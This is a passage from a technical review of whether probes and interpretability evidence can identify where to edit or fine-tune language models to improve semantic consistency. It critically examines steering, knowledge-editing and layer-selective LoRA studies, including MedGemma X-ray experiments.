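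Fine-tuning did better than the edit on both measures on four of the five datasets, often by a wide margin. On the fifth, capitals, it made the answers more alike but less accurate. Fine-tuning took 12 to 23 times as much computation as the edit, but still less than three GPU hours per dataset. Editing the fine-tuned model added only 0.12 points of accuracy on RobustSST2 and nothing on RobustBOOLQ.

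### Random components and noisy edits

Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of components mattered. On RobustMRPC, editing the same number of randomly chosen components lowered accuracy to 61.51%, with 23 fewer correct cases than without any edit. When they kept the probe-selected components but shifted their activations in random directions, accuracy fell to 64.46%. They conclude that selecting the right components is critical.

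However, the random components probably also received worse edits. A head's output in this model has 128 numbers. If a head carries no information about agreement and each number has a standard deviation of s, sampling error alone will make the averages over 200 consistent and 200 inconsistent prompts differ by a vector about 1.1s long. Halving that vector and multiplying it by 5 shifts the output by about 2.8s in an arbitrary direction. The control shows that this way of computing an edit fails at randomly chosen components, but a better edit at the same components might succeed.

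### Editing features at one layer

*LF-Steering* edits sparse autoencoder features at the layer whose probe is most accurate. The autoencoder turns that layer's 4,096-number hidden states into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any token. To find the relevant features, the researchers collected 500 pairs of wordings in which the model answered one wording u correctly and the other wording v incorrectly. For each feature z_i, they computed

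g_i = mean of |z_i(u) − z_i(v)|

and selected those with g_i above 0.1. When a new prompt activates a selected feature, the method changes it to

z_i′ = z_i + αg_i, with α = 20.

g_i is an average of absolute differences, so it is never negative and the edit can only strengthen a feature, even one that is mainly active when the model answers incorrectly. If a feature is 0 for every correctly answered wording and 1 for every incorrectly answered one, g_i is 1 and the edit raises the feature from 1 to 21, so the formula evidently does not move every feature towards its value in successful prompts.

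One of the features selected for RobustBOOLQ is active on phrases such as "Kindly answer 'yes' or 'no'", which suggests another explanation for the improvement. The unedited model was only 46.4% accurate on these yes-or-no questions, so some of its replies may have been neither "yes" nor "no". Strengthening the feature may have made the model follow the requested format more often. That would be useful, but it would not show that the layer represents whether two questions are equivalent.

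The researchers also ran two controls on this dataset. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 66.4% with the selected layer and features, but only to 58.4% with a randomly selected layer and 51.1% with random features. The random layer thus achieved 12 of the 20 points gained, and the other 8 depended on the choice of layer. On 1,000 test cases, an 8-point difference is unlikely to be sampling error.

But comparing the selected layer with a single random layer is little help in judging it against the other 31. If the probe had picked a layer no better than average, that layer would still beat one random layer about half the time. The chance would fall to one in 20 only if it had to beat 19 random layers. The paper also does not identify the random layer, which may have been one of layers 17 to 32, the half of the model where the probes scored highest.

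The type of edit seems to have mattered more than the layer. Three other edits at the same selected layer, which changed the hidden state directly instead of its sparse features, reached only 50.5%, 53.9% and 55.7%, while the feature edit reached 58.4% even at a random layer. A good or poor result at a probe's chosen layer may therefore reflect the edit more than the layer.

### Optimised edits at random heads

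A researcher can separate the quality of an edit from its location by looking for the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They started from inference-time intervention, an earlier method that trains a probe on every head and selects the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. It then shifts those heads' outputs along the difference between their average activations for true and false answers.

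Wang and Veitch applied this simple edit to the selected heads and to 16 random sets of 16 heads, then compared the results on TruthfulQA. They multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, because a model can avoid false statements by giving uninformative answers. Editing the selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This is a far more thorough random control than either consistency study used, and the result with this edit supports the locate-then-edit argument.

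They then trained the edit instead of computing it from averages. The training objective raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a set margin. If r is the residual stream after a layer's attention step and o holds the outputs of all the layer's heads, the edit is

r′ = r + (a · o) Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h.

The matrix W_h is the model's own map from head h to the residual stream. Training sets the vectors b_h, which determine what the edit adds, and the vector a, which determines how strongly the edit is applied for a given input. The edit is a rank-1 LoRA adapter restricted to the chosen heads.

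At the 16 heads the probes selected, the trained edit worked about as well as training adapters at every head in the model. But it often worked just as well at 16 random heads, including sets for which the simple edit had failed. According to Wang and Veitch, the selected heads had the earlier advantage because the probe and the simple edit depend on the same activation statistics. Where a probe does badly, the difference between the averages is mostly noise, so an edit computed from that difference does badly too. The random components in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have failed for the same reason.

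Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as editing the selected set and as adapters at every head, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. Five out of 24 is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 42%. If the same rate holds for all 1,024 heads, between about 70 and 430 of them would work as well. With so many effective heads, an edit's success at one of them doesn't show that truthfulness is located only there.

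Effectiveness still varied by location in the experiment, with 19 of the 24 single heads less effective. Even with trained edits, the probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of scoring what the model writes. The test also has a weakness. The sum covers only the chosen heads, but a · o can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at a random head may succeed by using information from other heads. Restricting a to the chosen head as well would make the test stricter.

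The experiment covers only one model and one behaviour, and nobody has repeated it for semantic consistency, which might be more localised than truthfulness. Still, it shows that an edit at one place can work extremely well and beat random controls even when the behaviour is not located there. The edits by Yang and colleagues and in *LF-Steering* therefore cannot establish where inconsistency originates.

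### Causal tracing and edits to facts

Researchers who edit facts had already run into a similar problem, although they located facts by intervention instead of with probes. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which they add noise to the subject of the prompt in the altered run, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in". Causal tracing inspired ROME, which inserts a new fact by changing the weights of one MLP.

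Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME works better at layers where tracing finds a fact. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reproduced correctly, and tried to replace each with a false one at several layers. The layer number alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

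These figures overstate the layer's importance, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance presumably comes from failures at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

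Tracing helped most in the editing task that closely resembled tracing itself, where fine-tuning had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. There, tracing explained an additional 3% of the variance, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Even so, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override information added at others.

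Later work mostly supports them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same weak relationship in further models, and selects layers by other means. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order rather than from left to right. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) likewise dispute that finding the parameters relevant to a piece of knowledge indicates effective removal of it.

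The layer that tracing identifies can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different prompts and located it at layers 16, 12 and 20. Repairing a model's consistency at the traced layer would then mean changing a different layer for each paraphrase.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing tends to find the components that extract a fact for the output, rather than the earlier ones that look it up, and that edits are more robust when they target the lookup. If so, localisation can help editing, and it failed to do so before because researchers had located the wrong step. Consistency probes could have the same problem, because they tend to score highest close to the output.

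### When the right place resists editing

Editing a model at a correctly identified location may still not work. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations that were correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on matrix determinants and integration by parts, and found that all five usually settled on the wrong sign in the last quarter of their layers. They then subtracted a single direction for the minus sign from the residual stream.

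In Llama-3.3-70B, this edit reversed the sign in 13 of 14 new integration errors in which the model had written a minus. It succeeded in 24 to 70% of cases in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, depending on the model and task. In Phi-4, it changed almost nothing, although the decision occurred at a similar depth and was just as well localised. The decision in Phi-4 spans about 15 layers, and the model's preference for the sign it writes is much stronger, with a median lead of 17.8 on the answer-margin scale, or odds of more than 50 million to 1.

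Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar also applied the edit to correct answers, a control that would be useful for consistency edits too. In Llama, the edit left all 72 correct plus signs in the test intact but damaged correct minus signs. The edit had pushed the model towards plus without making it better at choosing the right sign. If the researchers had tested only wrong minus signs, this push would have looked like a repair of the model's arithmetic.

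Later layers can also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) selected a layer by probe accuracy and steered along the probe's weights there. The effect disappeared within a few layers, but steering a range of layers made it last until the output. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that the number of attention heads an edit needs depends on the task. A few heads were enough for translation into English, but translation from English worked better with 64 or 128. If consistency also depends on many components, a failed edit at the best-scoring one does not show that this component is irrelevant.

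### Probes as a way to narrow the search

A probe can help find places to edit even if it can't show where a behaviour originates. Training a small classifier for every head and MLP takes much less compute than generating and scoring answers after editing each one. The probe is worth using if the places it ranks highly are better to edit than the average place, which seems to depend on the model and the task.

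In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) ranked the layers of speech recognition models by probe accuracy and by the benefit of steering at each layer. To steer, they shifted the activations of recordings from groups with higher error rates towards the average activations of groups with lower ones. For sex in Whisper, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.004, and the best layer was 9 for the probe and 23 for steering. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 and 12. But the benefits were small throughout, and none of the 22 edits they reran lowered a group's word error rate by even 0.7 percentage points. One edit raised the share of recordings that the next layer's probe assigned to the target group from 8% to nearly 100%, but the error rate got slightly worse.

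In three models that process text, sound and images, probes gave some information about where to steer but did not identify the best layer. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steered these models towards emotions. The best layers for probing and steering were 7 to 10 layers apart, though probing and steering performance across layers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.55. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering at the probe's best layer, the last of 28, raised the measured probability of joy by only 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at a single middle layer raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much. The paper's headline figure of 26 times compares steering at the probe's best layer with steering at four other layers together.

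The relationship between probe accuracy and steering can also change with training. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. In one, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the other, probes did best at layers 8 to 10, where steering was more than twice as effective as at layers 5 to 7. A layer that suits both probing and steering in one model may be a poor choice in another with the same architecture.

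For semantic consistency, a sensible search would use the probe to shortlist places to edit, add some chosen at random, and optimise an edit of the same size at each. If edits at the shortlisted places work better on average on new paraphrases, the probe has made the search more efficient, even if the inconsistency begins elsewhere.

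## Fine-tuning only the layers that internal evidence selects

Targeted fine-tuning learns a correction through training, whereas researchers who edit activations usually compute it themselves. An adapter's output depends on its input, so it can respond differently to two wordings and make their answers more consistent, which a fixed vector can't do directly. Researchers still must choose which layers get adapters.

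### The procedure

A full run of the method has five steps:

1. Score every layer, for example with a paired probe for semantic consistency.
2. Choose how many of the highest-scoring layers to train.
3. Attach LoRA adapters to those layers and freeze the rest of the model.
4. Train the adapters on pairs of paraphrases.
5. Test the model on wordings that appeared in neither the scoring nor the training.

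Probes are only one way to score layers. *Aletheia* (2026) uses the size of each layer's gradients, *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses the similarity of representations, and *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) uses a form of activation patching.

There is no settled rule for how many layers to train. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* trains about 30% of them in its main reasoning experiments and suggests the top half as a default for a new model. With 5,000 training examples, training half the layers beat training all of them in each of eight models, by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. In a 34-layer model, these fractions correspond to 10 or 17 layers.

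Training can encourage consistency either with a loss that penalises differences between the model's answers to two wordings of a question, or by giving both wordings the same target answer. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) takes the second approach. It collects GPT-4's consistent answers to paraphrased questions and uses them to train two Llama models with LoRA. If GPT-4 consistently gives a wrong answer, the smaller models will learn that answer too.

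The test on new wordings matters because a model can learn to treat the training paraphrases alike without becoming more consistent in general. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several ways of making models less sensitive to prompt wording. After training, the gap between the best and worst prompt was still 40 to 57% of performance. Two methods with special losses reduced the quantities those losses penalise, but the effect did not generalise, and the methods often did no better than using one prompt template per training batch.

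*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found something similar in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from written instructions. When trained with an explicit consistency loss, the model succeeded 84.4% of the time with the standard instructions, 81.6% with paraphrases and 81.2% with wordings that were not in the training data. Paraphrasing lowered success by 2.8 points, compared with 4.0 points in a control that only replaced half of the training instructions with paraphrases. Both estimates have 95% intervals that extend at least 5 points either way, so the consistency loss had no clear benefit.

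Ordinary fine-tuning can also change how sensitive a model is to wording. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore tests the same model on the same reworded instructions before and after training. A study of targeted fine-tuning needs the same control. Without it, researchers may credit the consistency loss with an effect that any training on the task would have had.

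### Which hidden states training can change

The residual update shows which parts of a model an adapter can affect. With θ_l for the weights of layer l, it is

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l; θ_l).

The first hidden state, h_0, depends only on the input. The next, h_1, also depends on θ_0, and in general h_k depends on θ_0 to θ_(k−1). Therefore

∂h_k/∂θ_l = 0 for every k ≤ l.

When the model produces the first word of an answer, training layer l can change h_(l+1) and later hidden states, but not the states that enter layer l or any earlier layer. In a longer answer, a changed word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the states in early layers can change too. Freezing a later layer fixes its weights, but its output can still change because it receives different inputs.

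For two paraphrases p and q, let d_l be the difference between their hidden states, h_l(p) − h_l(q). The update gives

d_(l+1) = d_l + [f_l(h_l(p)) − f_l(h_l(q))].

Suppose the term in brackets at layer 17 eventually flips the answer. Training an earlier layer can change the inputs to layer 17 so that this term never arises, and training layer 17 can change how it responds to those inputs. Layers 18 and above receive the resulting difference, so training them can only cancel it or stop it from affecting the answer.

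Cancelling works only if the later layers still have the information they need. Suppose the evidence in an X-ray gives a margin of 3 in favour of yes, and layer 17 subtracts 5 whenever the question is formal. The margin is then 3 for a casual question and −2 for a formal one. If the residual stream still shows that the question was formal, a later layer can add the 5 back. But if only the margin remains, the case looks the same as a casual question with a margin of −2 about an X-ray with no sign of disease, so no later layer can correct the first without spoiling the second. In practice, the residual stream carries a lot of information forward, so late corrections are often possible.

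The earliest layers are not always the best to train. An early adapter affects everything the model does afterwards, including its answers to prompts it already handled well. It also acts before the model has done much to relate "pleural effusion" to "fluid around the lungs". Some problems also arise in late layers. Whereas *LAET* (Ahad, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) trains whichever layers a classifier ranks highest, *LinguaMap* trains only the final layers, to fix cases in which a model gives the right answer in the wrong language. Training late layers may also be enough when paraphrases change only the format of a reply.

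A consistency probe can score high at layers well after the ones that caused a difference, so the layer where it scores highest doesn't show whether an earlier layer could have prevented that difference.

### The feature behind the choice of layers 15 to 19

Sadanandan and Behzadan's study of MedGemma-4B comes closest to testing this argument. They used a sparse autoencoder, rather than a probe, to choose which layers to train. In 158 cases where a paraphrase had flipped the model's answer, they looked for features at layer 17 whose activation changed a lot between the two wordings, and feature 3818 stood out.

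Their paper on mechanistically guided LoRA tests this feature's effect on only one pair of questions, the pleural effusion case. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the test on all 158 cases. Undoing the change in the feature recovered 44.8% of the shift in the answer margin on average (95% interval 40.1 to 49.5%) and restored the original answer in 23 cases, or 15%. In 43 cases, it recovered less than a quarter of the shift. The same procedure moved the margin by only 0.03 on average in 158 pairs where the model had answered consistently. The feature clearly affects the answers, but undoing its change is not enough to reverse most flips.

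It is less clear what the feature represents. According to PSF-Med, it responds to formal language, with activations of 280 to 340 for "Is X present?" and at most 50 for "Does this show X?" The LoRA paper reports an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. Neither account fits the pleural effusion case well, because both of its questions ask about presence and neither is casual, yet only one activated the feature.

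The feature can also change a lot without the answer flipping. Among 30 pairs that the model answered consistently, the feature changed by more than 10 units in three, including one where it changed by 185.

Still, setting the feature to zero reduces flips without any training. When Sadanandan and Behzadan did this for every prompt, the flip rate on chest X-ray questions fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting every question into one standard form lowered the flip rate to 12.4% and accuracy by only 0.6 points. Combining the two lowered the flip rate to 9.2%. Any fine-tuning method should have to outperform these training-free alternatives.

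### A loss that rewards agreement and accuracy

Sadanandan and Behzadan attached rank-16 adapters to the attention and MLP weights of layers 15 to 19 and froze the image encoder. They fine-tuned on 500 pairs of yes-or-no questions for three epochs, or about 190 updates.

The first part of their loss compares the model's answers to the two wordings. If p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of yes, it is the symmetric KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

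L_consistency = ½[D(p_1‖p_2) + D(p_2‖p_1)]

With only two possible answers, this simplifies to

L_consistency = ½(p_1 − p_2)(m_1 − m_2),

where m_1 and m_2 are the answer margins. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the margins differ by 1.79 and the loss is ½ · 0.3 · 1.79 = 0.27. For margins of 8 and 4, the gap is more than twice as large, but both probabilities are close to 1 and the loss is only 0.04. The loss therefore puts most of its pressure on pairs that are close to flipping or have already flipped.

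When the researchers trained with this loss alone, the model learned within one epoch to answer yes to every question. Its accuracy dropped from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions for which yes was correct.

They prevented the collapse by adding a second term that rewards the correct answer y under both wordings:

L_accuracy = −log p_1(y) − log p_2(y)

L = L_consistency + λ · L_accuracy, with λ = 1

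If yes is correct in the first example, the accuracy term is 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62, for a total loss of 0.89. A model that always gives yes a probability of 0.99 has no consistency loss, but its accuracy loss is 9.2 whenever the correct answer is no and averages 4.6 per pair on balanced data.

With the combined loss, the number of flips on 158 test questions fell from 23 to 7, or from 14.6% to 4.4%. Even if all seven remaining flips were on questions that had not flipped before, the net drop of 16 would be nearly three standard errors. The mean margin difference fell from 1.63 to 0.33. The model got 130 questions right, compared with 133 before, and answered yes to 76 and no to 82, so it had not collapsed into always giving the same answer.

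The improvement partly carried over to PadChest, a Spanish hospital's X-ray dataset that was not used for training. On 250 balanced questions, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

The study includes no run trained with the accuracy term alone. That term already pushes the model towards the same answer for both wordings, since both have the same target. Ordinary training on paraphrases might account for much of the gain, given that special consistency losses added little in the comparisons by Sadrieh and Štefánik.

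### Early, middle and late layers

Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained other ranges of layers and compared them on 355 validation examples:

| Layers trained | Number of layers | Mean margin difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.87 | |
| 0–10 | 11 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 5–9 | 5 | 0.30 | 84% |
| 0–33 (all) | 34 | 0.34 | 82% |
| 15–19 | 5 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25–33 | 9 | 0.70 | 63% |

Fine-tuning the layers around feature 3818 worked less well than fine-tuning either early range, and slightly less well than fine-tuning the whole model. The researchers' explanation is that early adapters prevent sensitivity to phrasing from developing, while later adapters have to correct it afterward. This fits the argument from the residual update, but they did not test it, for instance by measuring whether feature 3818 still differs between paraphrases after the early layers are fine-tuned.

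Training layers 25 to 33 can't change anything at layer 17, so feature 3818 must respond to each prompt exactly as before. Yet training them reduced the margin difference by 63%. A model can evidently become much more consistent while the internal difference that seemed to explain its inconsistency remains.

The layer ranges differ in size, which makes some of the comparisons hard to interpret. The reported parameter counts are also puzzling. The paper reports 4.4 million trained parameters for layers 15 to 19 and 7.9 million for layers 25 to 33, or about 0.88 million per layer in both cases. At that rate, layers 0 to 10 should have 9.6 million, but the paper gives half that, 4.8 million. The researchers may have used a lower rank there, or the figure may be a mistake.

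Comparing layers 5 to 9 with layers 15 to 19 is cleaner because both ranges have five layers. The margin difference is 0.08 smaller for the early range. But the difference between training layers 0 to 10 and training all layers is also 0.08, and a model with adapters in every layer could in principle match the early-only model by leaving the other adapters at zero. Its worse result suggests that the outcome depends on how well training happens to go as well as on which layers have adapters. The paper gives no results for repeated runs, so the advantage of layers 5 to 9 could be due to chance. The late layers are far enough behind that chance is a less likely explanation.

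The flip rate doesn't show which range of layers is best to fine-tune, because every range brought it to zero on the validation set. Those zeros may not mean much, since the researchers don't report how many flips the model made on these examples before fine-tuning, and they put the rate for question pairs in standard evaluation sets at only 0.16%. At that rate, 355 pairs would contain fewer than one flip on average.

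Margin differences also shrink when a model becomes less confident. If the margins for two wordings go from 5 and 3 to 1 and 0.6, the difference falls by 80%, even though the model still favours yes for both and the ratio of the margins is unchanged. Accuracy and average margins for each range would show whether this happened, but the comparison includes neither.

The study is also a limited test of how well internal evidence can rank layers. The LoRA paper analyses the feature only at layer 17. PSF-Med tracks it across seven layers, but the lowest is layer 10, so layers 0 to 9 have no score. The experiment does show that finding an influential feature at one layer was not enough to identify the best layers to train. A paired probe trained at every layer might have led to a different choice of layers.

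### What training five layers preserves

Training only a few layers may have a different advantage, which is that it leaves more of the model as it was. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared adapters on layers 15 to 19 with adapters on all 34 layers, using X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In each cell, the first number is accuracy and the second is the flip rate per paraphrase, both in per cent:

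| Model | MIMIC-CXR (US) | PadChest (Spain) | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3 / 6.7 | 59.0 / 13.1 | 57.2 / 12.7 |
| Layers 15–19 trained | 89.9 / 4.2 | 82.1 / 7.5 | 74.7 / 8.5 |
| All layers trained | 84.3 / 3.3 | 40.0 / 10.3 | 53.5 / 5.8 |

Training only layers 15 to 19 lowered the flip rate and raised accuracy on all three datasets. Training all layers gave the lowest flip rate on two of them but reduced accuracy on all three. The five-layer model's 23-point rise in accuracy on PadChest is probably misleading. In another sample from PadChest, 81% of the correct answers were yes, and a model can do well on such data by answering yes more often. On the balanced PadChest questions, the gain was only 3 points. The comparison also doesn't include training five early layers or five random ones, so it can't show that the choice of layers 15 to 19 mattered.

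In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) checked whether the trained models still use the X-ray. They call a case dangerous if the model gives the same answer to all paraphrases and keeps that answer when there is no image. On 98 balanced questions, training layers 15 to 19 lowered the share of cases with at least one flip from 42.9% to 20.4%, but raised the share of dangerous cases from 25.5% to 58.2%. Training all layers lowered the share with flips to 4.1% and raised the dangerous share to 78.6%.

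These figures overstate the problem. A model could always be right and consistent when it sees the image, and say yes whenever there is none. On balanced questions, half of its answers would stay the same without the image, so half of its cases would count as dangerous. The share of dangerous cases also rises as answers become more consistent, even if the model uses the image just as much as before.

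A fairer measure is the share of all answers, consistent or not, that stay the same without the image. It rose from 55% to 65% with five layers trained and to 81% with all layers trained. The increase to 65% is uncertain because there were only 98 questions, but on 861 questions from PadChest the share rose from 43% to 72% with five layers trained and to 78% with all layers trained. Some of the consistency therefore seems to come from relying less on the X-ray. By contrast, setting feature 3818 to zero slightly reduced the share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image, from 66.4% to 63.1%.

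### Layers chosen by a classifier

Ahad and colleagues use probes to choose layers, but for ordinary classification tasks, mainly in finance. They worked with three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each input, they took the last token's hidden state at every layer. They then trained a single small neural network to predict the label from any layer's hidden state. Since all layers share this network, a layer that represents the label differently from the others may score badly even if a probe trained only on that layer could predict the label well.

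The researchers then compared the layers on two measures, accuracy (m_1) and the F1 score (m_2), which balances missed cases against false alarms. They allowed a margin δ for each, equal to half its standard deviation across layers. The paper states the selection rule in two ways. In the text, a layer l stays unless some other layer l′ satisfies both

m_1(l′) ≥ m_1(l) + δ_1 and m_2(l′) ≥ m_2(l) + δ_2.

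In the pseudocode, a layer stays only if it comes within the margin of the highest value on both measures:

m_1(l) ≥ max m_1 − δ_1 and m_2(l) ≥ max m_2 − δ_2.

These rules can disagree. Suppose one layer has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 score of 80%, another has 85% and 86%, and both margins are 2 points. The rule in the text keeps both layers, since neither beats the other on both measures, while the rule in the pseudocode keeps neither. Accuracy and F1 usually rise and fall together, so the rules probably select similar layers.

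After selecting the layers, LAET trains all their weights, not just small adapters. In one setting it trained 17 layers with 2.0 billion parameters. Each chosen layer then makes its own prediction through the shared network, and LAET uses the majority prediction.

With Phi-3.5-mini, LAET was 89% accurate on the sentiment of financial news, compared with 80% for LoRA and 86% for DoRA, a variant of LoRA. On news headlines, it reached 98%, compared with 93% and 94%. But LoRA had slightly lower error when predicting sentiment scores. On stock movements, probe accuracy was often around 50% at every layer, which left little basis for choosing any of them, and the trained models were only 53 to 59% accurate. Some of the high scores are also uninformative. On one fraud dataset, accuracy rounded to 100%, but the correlation between predictions and labels was zero, as it would be for a model that never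 reports fraud.

LAET's gains over LoRA can't show that its layer selection works, because LAET also trains far more parameters and combines the predictions of many layers. There is no control with randomly chosen layers. The closest comparison is with a looser selection rule, which kept 25 to 30 layers instead of 15 to 22 and achieved similar accuracy. This suggests that some layers don't need training, but it isn't evidence that the classifier picked the right ones.

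Probe scores are also more directly relevant to LAET than to LoRA training. LAET reads its predictions from the chosen layers, so a layer where the label is easy to read is directly useful. In a model that answers through its last layer, a high probe score at layer 15 has no such direct connection to the answer.

### A proposal without results

*Probing-Guided Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Balancing Linguistic Adaptation and Safety* (Tiwari, 2025) proposes combining linear probes with LoRA for chatbots that persuade or negotiate. The probes would identify which attention heads and MLPs are associated with adapting to the user and which with unsafe output. LoRA would then either train the first group and freeze the second, or train the two groups with different strengths.

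The abstract describes an evaluation, but the three-page paper contains no measurements, only a section on expected results. Freezing components may also fail to protect safety. If LoRA trains anything in earlier layers, the frozen components receive different inputs and may no longer behave as they did before.

### Probe-selected layers against random heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) ran a fuller test in *LoFiT*, but they trained models to give correct answers rather than consistent ones. Their method selects about 3% of the attention heads, adds a trained vector to their outputs, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They compared several ways of choosing the heads on three models and three tasks: TruthfulQA, a test of reasoning about family relationships, and a test of reasoning from altered facts.

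| How the heads were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All heads in the layer with the best probe | 67.2% |
| Random heads | 69.4% |
| Heads with the best individual probes | 71.9% |
| Heads that changed most in a first round of training | 73.4% |

Fine-tuning the layer that probed best gave lower average accuracy than fine-tuning randomly chosen heads, but the whole shortfall comes from one of the nine combinations of model and task. For Llama 2 13B on TruthfulQA, training the selected layer gave an accuracy of 31.5%, barely above the model's 29.1% before fine-tuning, while training random heads gave 54.3%. Across the other eight combinations, the averages were nearly equal, at 71.6% for the selected layer and 71.3% for random heads.

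Part of the reason may be that training every head in one layer concentrates all the changes at a single depth, whereas random heads are spread over many layers. Yin and colleagues did not train randomly chosen whole layers, a comparison that would have separated the two explanations. Choosing heads by probing them individually worked better, beating random heads by 2.5 points. Choosing them by a short trial of training worked better still, probably because the trial measures how much a head can contribute when trained, which a probe doesn't.

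### The experiment nobody has reported

No published study appears to train a paired linear probe for semantic consistency at every layer, fine-tune the highest-scoring layers, and compare the result with fine-tuning the same number of other layers. *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* uses this kind of probe, but to choose components for editing. Sadanandan and Behzadan train for consistency and compare different layers, but choose the layers based on a single feature. LAET and LoFiT use probes to select what to train, but their probes predict the correct label or answer from one input at a time.

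Their results can't simply replace the missing ones. A correctness probe tests for information that training is meant to strengthen, so a high score may at least mean that the layer already contains something useful for training to build on. But a consistency probe often scores high because it detects a difference between prompts that training is meant to remove.

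## Layer-selection rules compared

A paired probe is only worth training if it picks better layers than methods that need less compute do. Several recent studies choose layers for LoRA without a probe, or train a fixed part of the model, and their results are a baseline for the probe to beat. These results are only indirect evidence about consistency, because almost all of the studies train models for general tasks such as mathematics.

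The practice began with image classifiers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Yoonho Lee and colleagues (2023) trained one block of layers at a time to adapt classifiers to new data. The best block depended on how the data had changed: the first layers for blurred or noisy images, middle layers for new varieties of familiar classes, and the last layers when the relation between images and labels had changed. A paraphrase is a little like blur, because it changes the input but not the right answer, which suggests training early layers. The comparison of layer ranges in MedGemma-4B fits this.

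### Gradients and residual signal

The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss changes as a layer's weights change. *Aletheia* adds up the gradient's length over five batches of training data,

g_l = Σ_b ‖∇L(x_b)‖, with the gradient taken over the weights of layer l,

and puts adapters on the half of the layers with the highest g_l. In ten models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 16 to 28% less training time than all-layer LoRA, or 23% less on average. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about 2 points of all-layer LoRA. But the test used only 200 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

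In a comparison on three models, the half-adapted versions had 10 to 18% higher loss on held-out data than all-layer LoRA, even though they got 250 training steps instead of 200 to use up the time they had saved. The faster training is not evidence that gradients are a good way to choose layers, because adapting any half of the layers would save time and the paper reports no run with random layers.

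Gradients also depend on the size of a layer's activations. For a weight matrix, the gradient is the product of the layer's input and an error signal from later layers, so doubling the input doubles the gradient. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, correct for this with a score they call the projected residual norm:

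R_l = (average gradient length at layer l) / √(average squared length of the adapter's input)

Suppose one layer has a gradient of length 4 and an input of length 2, and a second layer has a gradient and an input that are both of length 6. The second layer has the larger gradient, but its R_l is 1, while the first layer's is 2. The researchers record R_l on a "Layer Card", along with the resources needed to train each layer and the layer's results on earlier tasks.

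In tests on two GPT-2 models and three text-generation datasets, training the four layers with the highest R_l gave worse results than training four random layers in five of the six cases. Layers with middling scores did best in four cases, and evenly spaced layers did best in the other two. The earliest layers had the highest scores, but their inputs vary in only a few directions, which makes adapters there hard to train. A layer can therefore have a large potential gain that training fails to achieve.

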